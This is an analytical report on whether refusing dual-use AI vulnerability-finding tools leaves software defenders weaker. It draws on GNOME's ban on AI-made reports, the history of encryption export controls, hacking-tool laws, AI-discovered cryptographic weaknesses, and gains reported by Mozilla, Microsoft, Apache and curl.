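# When principled refusal of dual-use AI tools leaves defenders weaker

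## What it means to refuse a dual-use tool, and the case against refusing

A dual-use tool is a tool, method or piece of knowledge that serves both attack and defence. AI programs that search source code for security flaws are a current example. Maintainers can use them to find and repair flaws, and criminals can use them to find a way in. For moral or safety reasons, some people refuse to use, build or share such tools. Critics answer that attackers will use them anyway, so refusing mostly harms the people the refuser was supposed to protect. The dispute is older than AI and also appears in arguments over encryption and research on dangerous pathogens.

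Many projects within GNOME, the free desktop software that many Linux computers run, have adopted a policy that a developer first wrote for Loupe, the GNOME image viewer. It bans contributions generated by large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude), including issue reports, in which outsiders tell a project that something is broken. Michael Catanzaro, who handled GNOME's incoming security reports, asked the projects to reconsider. In *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports*, Catanzaro (2026) did not object to a ban on AI-written code, but thought that rejecting valid reports punished users. The following month, GNOME (2026) announced that he would stop forwarding vulnerability reports to projects with the ban, because the overwhelming majority now contain AI-generated text. He would close each report and tell the maintainers that it existed. Maintainers could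 not read the reports themselves because they had no access to the confidential tracker, though he suggested changing that. Any project could have reports forwarded again by adding an exception to its policy.

A maintainer might learn that someone had found a hole in the program without learning where it is. The code is public, and no policy can stop a stranger from using a model to search it for holes. Valsorda (2026), a former head of security for the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that attackers no longer need to read a leaked report, because they can ask their own LLM.

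### Terms

The term "dual use" comes from arms control. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Export officials still use it for anything with both a civilian and a military use. In wider debate, it covers anything made for a good or harmless purpose that someone could use for harm. Neither sense quite fits the flaw-finder, because it is not especially military and its harmful use is not a side effect. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) gives the example of automated penetration testing, software that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Defenders and intruders want the same output from it, so this report defines dual use in terms of attack and defence.

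An attacker is anyone who tries to cause harm, and a defender is anyone who tries to prevent it. One actor can be both, such as a government that guards its own networks and breaks into other people's.

The offence-defence balance is how easy attack is relative to defence with a given technology. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, treat AI as largely neutral in itself, since the same system may favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. They also expect attackers to have an edge fairly often, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than covering them all. They argue from examples rather than measurements, so this is a presumption that may not hold in any given field. The balance also usually describes a world in which both sides use the technology. If defenders refuse a tool that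 attackers use, it can favour attackers even if it would favour defenders when everybody had it.

Principled abstention is declining, for moral or safety reasons, to use, build, publish, supply or accept help from a tool one could have. This definition rules out several cases that look the same from outside, in which the reason is different or the tool was never available.

Principled refusal is most easily confused with caution about an unproven tool. In *Against Vibes Part 2*, Bowman (2026) goes through the common ethical objections to generative AI and finds that the complaint about poor output is a claim about technical capability. That objection would lapse if the models improved. This suggests testing whether a person would still refuse the tool if it worked perfectly. The GNOME policy gives two reasons, low quality and likely copyright violations, and only the copyright reason passes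 this test.

Refusing for lack of time, money or skill is different from refusing on principle. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a very widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for bug reports after junk submissions swamped the scheme. He estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports in 2025 were legitimate, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Stenberg does not object to AI on principle, and curl's developers run AI scanners on their own code. Schwartz (2026), a Gentoo Linux developer writing on the oss-security mailing list, thinks that most projects with bans are in a similar position, because sorting real findings from "slop" burns volunteers out until nobody is left to fix anything. If he is right, many of these projects would stop refusing if they had paid staff. He may be only partly right about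 GNOME. Replying to a similar objection, Catanzaro said that only the image editor GIMP was then receiving AI-generated reports in bulk, that those reports were good, and that the earlier flood had come from a reward programme since closed.

A defender has not refused a tool if the supplier denied it access. *Asymmetry by Design* discusses differential access, under which AI developers give some users stronger capabilities than others. A hospital denied those capabilities may be as exposed as one that refused them on principle, but the supplier made that decision.

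Obeying a binding collective ban is also not abstention in this sense. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites the 2013 amendment to the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states, and the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, both of which put intrusion software under export control. A company that doesn't export such software because of these rules knows that its law-abiding competitors face them too. An abstainer usually has no such assurance and practises unilateral restraint, holding back without any agreement that others will. Conditional restraint lies between the two, since the actor holds back, or offers to, only while others do the same.

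### Five ways to refuse

The simplest form of refusal is not using a tool. *Why I Don't Use AI* (Balaam, 2025) is a programmer's account of avoiding LLMs where he can. People can also refuse to build a tool. An engineer might decline to write an agent that breaks into networks unsupervised, even for a customer who only wants to test its own networks.

Security researchers were arguing about whether to withhold flaws and attack tools long before LLMs. Advocates of full disclosure publish them to force the owner to act. Under responsible disclosure, the finder tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair, and then publishes. Someone who never publishes withholds more than either camp would. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* discusses this alongside a debate about whether it is ethical to teach newcomers penetration testing, which is much the same question applied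 to skills.

Refusing to supply a tool means having it and keeping it from some or all of the people who want it. A maker can do this customer by customer, or by building the tool to decline some requests or lack some abilities. The remaining form of refusal is rejecting AI-made help from others, as the GNOME projects did.

People combine these forms of refusal in ways their critics tend to miss. The GNOME policy is strict about reports but only discourages contributors from using AI to answer questions and find information. Bowman thinks using a generative model can be perfectly innocent, but he largely refuses to pay for one. The forms also differ in whom they affect. A maintainer who rejects AI-made reports doesn't deprive attackers of anything, but a supplier who withholds a model may deprive both attackers and defenders of it.

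### Why people refuse

The usual grounds are these:

- Training data and copyright: Balaam objects that AI companies trained their models on people's work regardless of licence, and a Georgia Tech article on "AI veganism" reports that users avoid AI more when they know that many creators never knowingly agreed to this.
- Labour: workers in Kenya, in Balaam's account, earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour for classifying material that traumatised many of those who had to read it.
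- Energy: data centres draw more and more electricity, much of it carbon-intensive, and AI is driving the growth.
- Concentration of power: Bowman, who rejects the other objections he examines, accepts that the AI industry is moving power from labour to capital and that people should not help it.
- Catastrophic risk: a capable model might help someone cause a disaster, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies could not rule out in 2025 that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.
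- Weapons: some engineers do not want their work to end up in military hands, whatever they built it for.

Nobody seems to know well how common each ground for refusal is. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethics-related reasons that scientists who program gave for not adopting AI tools, and counted 25 mentions of the environment, 24 of general concerns such as the companies' conduct and the training of models, and 13 of mistrust. These counts are small and come from people who chose to explain themselves, and much of the mistrust is caution by the perfect-tool test.

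People who refuse a tool over copyright, labour or energy object to how companies make and run it. Those who cite catastrophic risk or weapons object to what people may do with it, so they are already making an argument about security and may claim that they are the ones protecting the public.

### The argument that refusing is wrong

Put as strictly as possible, the case against refusing has five premises:

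1. Attackers will have the tool anyway.
2. The tool gives defenders protection that they cannot get otherwise.
3. Nobody makes good what the abstainer withholds.
4. Abstaining brings no gain that outweighs the loss, such as fewer accidents or restraint by others.
5. The people left exposed have a claim that outweighs the abstainer's reasons.

Therefore, abstaining is wrong.

The first four premises are claims about effects, and a rough formula shows how they fit together. Let *u* be the defensive uplift, the protection that the tool adds beyond what defenders could achieve without it. Let *r* be the replaceability of the abstainer's contribution, here the share of *u* that someone else will provide. Let *a* be the harm that attackers could do only because the abstainer had adopted or spread the tool, and *g* any other gain from abstaining. The net loss of protection from refusing is then

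*u*(1 − *r*) − *a* − *g*.

Premise 1 sets *a* near zero, premise 2 makes *u* large, premise 3 sets *r* near zero, and premise 4 keeps *g* too small to make up the difference. Suppose an AI review would find ten serious flaws that a project's maintainers would miss, and the distributors who package the program for users find and repair six of them. Refusing the review then leaves four flaws unrepaired, before subtracting anything for *a* and *g*. All four quantities come in degrees, so a refusal can be harmless, slightly harmful or disastrous, even when the motive is the same.

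In the GNOME case, premise 1 looks strong. The code is public, commercial models can read it, and Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' security analyses showing that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. The premise is much harder to defend when attackers would get the tool only because a defender built or published it.

Premise 2 has support from practitioners. Catanzaro reviewed over 100 reports in four weeks that he strongly suspected were AI-generated. Their quality varied wildly, but he is sure that experienced people working with good models now find flaws that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. CNCF's *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, urges developers to find and fix such flaws before attackers use them. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) predicts that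 projects that learn to work with the tools will be better placed than those that ignore them. This is only a forecast, and OpenSSF belongs to the Linux Foundation, whose stakeholders, as Schwartz points out, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Valsorda, however, thinks the bottleneck has moved from finding possible flaws to working out which are real, so a stranger's AI-made report offers little that maintainers could not get by running a model themselves. If he is right, maintainers lose little by ignoring outside reports, provided they run such scans themselves.

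Other people do sometimes step in, which counts against premise 3. Catanzaro says that once a flaw is public and has an official identifier, outside contributors occasionally try to fix it. Schwartz had heard that the Linux Foundation was setting up a group called Akrites to publish repaired versions when maintainers were too slow, a plan that infuriated some maintainers. But a repair that comes only after the flaw is public provides only part of the benefit of an earlier one.

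Bowman is a critic of the AI industry, which makes his essay's bearing on premise 4 awkward. He suspects, though he admits it is debatable, that AI companies would stay as powerful as they are now even if everyone on earth boycotted them, because investors' money, not customers', sustains them. If he is right, *g* is tiny for anyone who refuses in order to weaken the industry, and their refusal needs another defence. People who refuse for safety reasons are better placed, since fewer accidents or a rival's restraint would count directly as protection.

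Premise 5 is a claim about duty. Wheeler (2026), a security specialist writing on the same mailing list as Schwartz, holds that projects which reject truthful reports put their users at risk. Schwartz answered that the AI companies are the ones putting users at risk, and that volunteers who have worked unpaid for years may draw a moral line. They could still disagree about this even if they agreed on every number in the formula. Another participant, Aaron (2026), suggested that distributors deny security support to such projects and that users avoid giving them untrusted data. That would help users who hear of a project's policy, but hardly anyone checks how an image viewer's developers handle bug reports before opening a photograph.

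A commenter on Catanzaro's post asked whether a project should also accept a valid report written by forced labour. Another reader dismissed the comparison as overblown. It is overblown as a comparison of degree, but it still shows that there can be a reason to refuse a report that is true and useful. Bowman's own ethics offers a different response. He denies that anyone can weigh one harm against another, and holds that when every available choice causes harm, no choice is unethical. Under this view, a maintainer who must either strengthen an industry they think harmful or leave users exposed does nothing unethical by choosing either, but the view gives no reason to reject premises 1 to 4.

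Premise 5 is almost redundant for someone who judges acts purely by their results, because they already think a large enough net loss makes the refusal wrong. Everyone else has to argue for the premise separately. A maintainer can concede that the ban leaves users less safe and still keep it, provided they can explain why their reasons outweigh the users' claim.

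## Would attackers have the tool anyway? Lessons from encryption and hacking tools

Premise 1 is a claim about what happens when somebody withholds a tool. Testing it means comparing the harm attackers do when they can get the tool with the harm they would do without it. The difference is the marginal effect of withholding:

marginal effect = harm with the tool available − harm that would occur regardless.

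Suppose criminals who download a newly published attack program break into 100 companies in a year, and would have broken into 90 with the tools they already had. Keeping the program private would have spared ten companies, so citing all 100 break-ins overstates the case for withholding it. Premise 1 is, in effect, that this difference, the marginal effect, is really close to zero. For anyone who might build, publish or supply a tool, the marginal effect is the quantity *a* in the net-loss formula.

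Premise 1 is usually safe to assume when people merely decline to use a tool, as in the GNOME case, but much less so when they decline to build, publish or supply one. Most of the evidence about builders, publishers and suppliers comes from encryption and hacking tools, which governments were trying to keep from the wrong people decades before LLMs.

### When release helps attackers more than defenders

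In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text-generating model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) observed that both sides of the debate over releasing the model had borrowed ideas from computer security, and asked whether those ideas suited AI.

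They call the issue in premise 1 counterfactual possession, meaning that an attacker would get the knowledge even if nobody published it, by working it out or hearing it from other attackers. Attackers must also be able to understand and apply the knowledge, which is easier with a finished program than with a research paper. Publication therefore matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are good enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Ready-made attack code widens this zone to include novices. A discovery that only a handful of scientists could make widens it to include even very capable attackers, who couldn't make the discovery themselves.

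This counts against a common defense of premise 1, that one attacker, usually a state, could build the tool unaided. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all the wrongdoers together, many of whom have far less talent and computing power than a state.

Releasing dual-use information can help defenders by giving them ideas or alerting them to a threat. How much it helps depends on whether they already knew about the threat, how many people will work on a remedy, whether an effective remedy exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The case for release is fairly strong for software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, many programs install it automatically, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. The case is weak for locks. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary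 one, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, since a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help anyone defend against one.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to be more like the locks than like software flaws. AI imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no patch can fix the habit of recognising people by their voices. Software that detects AI-made speech or text might help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and using it on phone calls could mean monitoring everybody's conversations. The defenders are also often large technology companies, which would probably have reached the same insight themselves and so gain little from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded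 that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

Shevlane and Dafoe's paper offers a framework with examples but no measurements. It also predates the tools in the GNOME dispute, which don't fit its account of AI well. An AI program that searches source code finds ordinary software flaws, which can be patched. By the paper's own factors, such a program belongs closer to computer security than to voice cloning, as long as a maintainer has time to write the patches. The experience of curl's developers suggests that this condition is hard to meet.

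Shevlane and Dafoe also think researchers should set aside the common argument that publishing is harmless because another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise ten laboratories could each publish on the ground that the other nine will. That seems right as advice to a field, but it doesn't settle what a single laboratory's refusal would achieve. If attackers can build the tool themselves, premise 1 holds whatever researchers decide, but if they need someone to supply it, the premise holds only because suppliers keep choosing to do so.

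### The encryption debate

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects banks and dissidents but also hides the messages of criminals and hostile governments. In the early 1990s US law treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could usually get permission to sell ordinary software abroad only with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave Americans a version with 128-bit keys and foreigners one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message encrypted with the export version in about eight days.

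By then strong encryption had already left the United States. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He had hurried to finish it because a Senate bill called on makers of communications equipment to let the government read messages when the law allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into a working program.

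The Clinton administration tried a different approach in 1993 with the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Its encryption was much stronger than the export grade, but two government agencies would each hold part of the key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine them. In 1994 Blaze, who later published the master-key research, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Few people outside government bought the chip. Even a perfect Clipper would have had trouble with premise 1, because a criminal who knew the government kept the keys could use PGP.

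At the start of 1997, the US government raised the export limit to 56 bits for companies that promised to work on government access. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit message in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. American companies were losing sales to foreign competitors that offered encryption US law barred them from exporting. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules and let companies sell retail products of any strength to nearly every country after a single review.

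The controls probably made ordinary foreign traffic easier to read for some years, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, and for most of the 1990s that was weak outside the United States. They were much less useful against capable adversaries, who had the strongest reasons to look for something better and could get PGP. In 1996, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that the government relax the controls step by step rather than abolish them.

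The dispute returned in 2014 and 2015, when the FBI's director and the British prime minister called for guaranteed access to encrypted messages. Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and 13 other specialists, including Blaze, responded with *Keys Under Doormats* (2015). They argued that such access would force developers to give up good practices such as deleting keys after use. They also argued that it would make systems more complicated, and so more likely to contain flaws, and that thieves would target whoever held the keys.

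In March 2015 researchers disclosed a weakness called FREAK in the encryption of web connections, and in May another called Logjam. Both existed because many servers still supported the export-grade encryption of the 1990s. Scans by the University of Michigan found that, when FREAK was disclosed, it affected 36.7% of the servers whose certificates browsers trusted and 26.3% of all servers that offered encrypted web connections. The public website of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was among the affected sites. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), by David Adrian, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and colleagues, found that Logjam affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains and 14.8% of the mail servers that offered encryption.

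A limit aimed at foreigners also left Americans exposed some two decades later, 15 years after the government had dropped it. These percentages count servers that were open to attack, whether or not anyone attacked them. The export rules were not the only cause. FREAK depended on programming errors, Logjam depended on a mistake in the protocol's design, and administrators could have switched off the old encryption at any time after 2000. But without the export rules, there would have been no weak version to leave switched on.

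### Rules that caught security researchers

Attempts to restrict hacking tools harmed defenders more immediately. In August 2007 Germany added section 202c to its criminal code, which made it a crime to produce, obtain or distribute a program whose purpose was to spy on or intercept other people's data. Attackers and security testers often use the same programs, and researchers could not tell how a court would treat theirs. The original developer of KisMAC, a program for examining wireless networks, stopped work on it. Stefan Esser, who had been publishing flaws in the programming language PHP, took his demonstration code off the web, and the research group Phenoelit closed its German site.

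The feared prosecutions of researchers did not follow. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed complaints from three people who worked with such programs, because the law did not apply to them. The court read the law narrowly, as covering only programs whose makers intended them to be used for crime, rather than any program that could be. Parliament later doubled the maximum sentence to two years. In November 2024, days before the governing coalition collapsed, the justice ministry finally published a draft exemption from the main hacking offences for people who look for flaws in order to report them.

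In December 2013 the Wassenaar states put intrusion software under export control to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. But their wording also covered technology for developing such software, which could include the details of new flaws that researchers send to colleagues and software makers in other countries. The US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, then withdrew it after receiving more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. That autumn Hewlett-Packard pulled out of Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws in phones for prize money, citing the difficulty of getting licences in time. A student at Northumbria University left working attack code out of his published dissertation, partly because of the new controls.

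In December 2017 the member states exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response. The United States issued a rule with similar exemptions in 2021. Correcting the agreement took four years, and bringing a workable version into US law took eight.

Governments imposed all of these limits, so none of these cases is principled abstention. Netscape had no moral objection to giving foreigners strong encryption, and KisMAC's developer stopped for fear of the law. The cases are still relevant to voluntary refusal, because a ban with criminal penalties is much stronger than one person's conscience. If the US government couldn't keep PGP from determined foreigners, a programmer could hardly have kept strong encryption from them by declining to write a similar program. The cases also suggest that when a rule is vague, the people who stop are those with jobs and reputations to lose, few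 of whom are attackers.

When one researcher refuses on principle, defenders probably lose less than these cases of legal restriction suggest. A law restricts everyone who might do the work, at least in the same country, whereas after a single refusal others can carry on, as developers outside Germany did with KisMAC. The loss would be closer to that in the legal cases if most of a profession refused on the same principle.

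### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Three decades after investigating Zimmermann, the US government is again worried about who can make or break codes. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that both companies' researchers, working independently on tests of unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves. The companies had told the US government about them, and said the public was in no immediate danger. They are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

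Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government have named the affected standards or explained whether the findings break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. The apparent remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the companies, these standards rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Three days before the joint statement, NSA (2026) had urged the operators of the most sensitive US systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

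The government may also have asked for something closer to refusal. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the results. Two days later, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed such accounts.

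Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had already argued against slowing discovery. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wants laboratories to keep making discoveries but be careful about what they disclose, especially when a finding threatens systems in use and defenders need time. She writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies, and that confidence in cryptographic systems comes from their surviving attempts to break them. Her article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The joint statement cites her and adds that "American labs are not the only research labs".

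This is premise 1 applied to research. The best evidence is that two companies made such discoveries independently, and VandeHei reports that Google, to a lesser extent, also told the government of unexpectedly fast progress. But all three are among the best-equipped AI developers, and they had models that nobody outside the companies could use. Their results show that leading developers could make these discoveries, but are weak evidence that a criminal group could and uncertain evidence that a foreign state could.

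The companies' own conduct is also evidence against the simple claim that attackers would have the tool anyway. Keeping the methods secret would have little point if attackers were going to get them soon regardless, so Anthropic and OpenAI evidently think secrecy makes some difference, at least for a while. This is consistent with Goldwasser's distinction between keeping a method secret and never looking for it. A laboratory that makes a discovery can warn people about it without revealing the method. A laboratory that never looks can't give that warning, so if a rival makes the discovery, defenders may learn of it only from the damage.

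However, attackers could not steal these findings if the research had never been done. The officials' fear about China is a reason to think that the research itself could put attackers ahead of where they would otherwise be, and neither Goldwasser nor the joint statement estimates that risk. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The argument depends more on how good that security is than on anything either side has said about the pace of mathematics.

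Cryptography falls between software flaws and door locks on Shevlane and Dafoe's factors. A fix exists, but it takes a long time to deploy. The NSA says that some devices contain cryptography that is difficult or impossible to update, so their owners may have to replace the hardware, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Upgrades won't protect the data they have already copied, though some of it becomes less useful each year they can't read it. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least acted on their own warning by bringing the upgrade of their systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

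Matthew Green, a cryptographer who worked on both *Keys Under Doormats* and the Logjam research, had commented on earlier AI findings in July. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing replacements for its old ones. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

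### How far behind the open models are

Very few attackers can train a leading AI model, but they can download an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run and alter it. Closed models are available only through the developer's service and come with limits that the developer can tighten. How long attackers must wait for an unrestricted model as capable as today's best closed models therefore depends on how far open models lag behind.

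*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla campaigns for open software and has some interest in showing a small gap, but its figure is longer than Raschka's for the best open model.

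The gap between open and closed models may not keep shrinking. In Mozilla's figures, the task length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in a little under a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a reason to doubt this. Better chips and algorithms make a given level of performance cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. But the same improvements let the richest developers do more with their larger budgets, so they tend to stay ahead and reach dangerous capabilities before those capabilities spread to everyone else. The leaders lose this advantage where performance has a ceiling. An attacker who needs only a fixed level of skill to break into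 a hospital's network will get it eventually, however far ahead the leaders are.

For AI models, premise 1 is roughly true over a year but false over a month. The 93-day lag is only a rough guide to attack tools, because it comes from scores that measure general ability. It also compares models that the public can use. The cryptographic findings came from unreleased models, so an attacker with open weights is more than 93 days behind the laboratories. A state that stole a laboratory's model would have no lag.

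The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose a weakness takes defenders six months to repair, and attackers do the same amount of damage each month until it is repaired. If both sides learn of it on the same day, defenders suffer six months of damage. If defenders start repairs four months before attackers learn of it, they suffer two. If they know for four months but do nothing until the first attack, they still suffer six months of damage, only later. The same happens if a supplier withholds a tool from everyone and defenders can't find the weakness without it. Delay helps when defenders get the tool first, or at least a warning precise enough to act on.

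Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies said in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Three months is plenty for a software project that can write a patch in two weeks and send it out automatically, but it is not much time to change cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves until the middle of 2027, about twice as long as the lag Raschka found, and they have more money and expertise than nearly anyone else who has to make the same change. A delay of that length makes almost no difference to an owner of equipment that can't be updated.

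Because open models lag, for the first few months after a release the best flaw-finding model may be one that defenders can rent but attackers can use only within its maker's limits. Some attackers get around those limits, and the defenders' advantage shrinks as open models catch up. A maintainer who refuses to use the model on principle during those months, and has no other way to find the same flaws, loses the head start that the limits on attackers were meant to provide.

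## How much AI adds to cyber defence

That head start is worth having only if the model finds flaws the maintainer would otherwise have missed, as premise 2 assumes. But someone who refuses a tool still has the money and hours it would have taken, and can spend them on something else. So the fair measure of defensive uplift is a comparison with the best alternative:

*u* = protection with the tool − protection from the best other use of the same money and time.

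Suppose a team spends a month on AI-generated reports and repairs ten serious flaws. If it could have repaired seven by reviewing code by hand for that month, the uplift is three. A powerful tool can add little if the alternative is nearly as good. If most of the reports are junk, the team may repair fewer flaws than it would have without them, which makes the uplift negative.

### Defenders with early access

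The largest reported gains come from organisations that AI companies chose to help. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, began searching its code with leading AI models in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

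The before-and-after comparison somewhat overstates how much AI helped, because Mozilla's team also worked around the clock. Mozilla warns others that they may have to put everything else aside. That effort would have produced some extra fixes without AI, but it's hard to believe that longer hours alone would have produced 14 times as many.

Mozilla describes two alternatives to Mythos Preview: fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of malformed input to see what breaks, and having elite researchers read the code and reason about it. Fuzzing reaches some parts of the code better than others, while elite researchers are few and their work is slow. Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and it has seen no flaw from the model that an elite researcher couldn't have found. The gain is therefore in cost and speed, and it should be larger for a small project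 that could never have hired such a researcher.

Mozilla concludes from this that defenders can finally win. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of skilled work finding it, which is worthwhile as long as defenders' machines can't easily find the same flaw. Once they can, the attacker loses that advantage, and the number of flaws is finite. Mozilla concedes in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to understand, and could gain flaws as fast as models find them. The argument also assumes that fixes reach users. That is less of a problem for Mozilla than for most software makers, because Firefox normally updates itself.

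Microsoft had access to the same model, Mythos, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. According to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt (2026), a slide at an internal meeting in May showed that Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, in April. The model was finding bugs faster than engineers could patch them. Many customers run SharePoint on their own servers, so they have to install the patches themselves.

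The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, used Claude Mythos 5 to scan 230 code repositories in three days in August. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (Apache Software Foundation, 2026) gives two reasons for the scans. Earlier scans of two projects had produced specific, well-reasoned findings. AI-made reports were also going to arrive whatever the foundation did, so it preferred to run the scans itself and give the model the context it needed. Projects were still working through the results when the foundation published its account, so the number of repositories scanned does not show how much safer the software became.

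None of these organisations compared a team using the model with a similar team that had the same money and hours but no model. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, and a donation from Anthropic paid for Apache's scans, so both had some reason to judge the model favourably. But a Microsoft manager said in an internal discussion among managers that the model lived up to the hype, even though Microsoft sells competing security tools.

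### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

Someone has to check what an AI model finds. In November 2026, GitHub, which hosts a large share of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft described a pilot in which they checked the findings themselves. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, write that the pilot turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six projects.

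A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes the process. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each problem was real and worked out a fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. This took about two days per project. Even if all seven researchers spent both days on every project, the total is 84 person-days, or a little over one usable report per person per day. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had reached a released version.

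If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings became reports. The filtering also removed duplicates, so this isn't the share of findings that were true. In Microsoft's earlier tests, by contrast, MDASH, the system behind the pilot, found all 21 flaws that Microsoft had planted in a test program and raised no false alarms, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Such a test is probably a poor guide to how much checking real projects need.

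A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program in the pilot, said that just understanding a security report usually took 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports made the work much faster. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library, said the bottleneck had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them, which depended on maintainers' limited time.

### What happened to curl

The curl project is the best-documented case of how security reports written with AI affect maintainers, because Stenberg publishes so much about it. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk he gave in February 2026 at FOSDEM, a free-software conference. Stenberg estimated that the share of reports describing a real security flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. One report from May 2025 blamed a function that did not exist and included convincing but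 fake output from a debugger, a program for inspecting other programs as they run.

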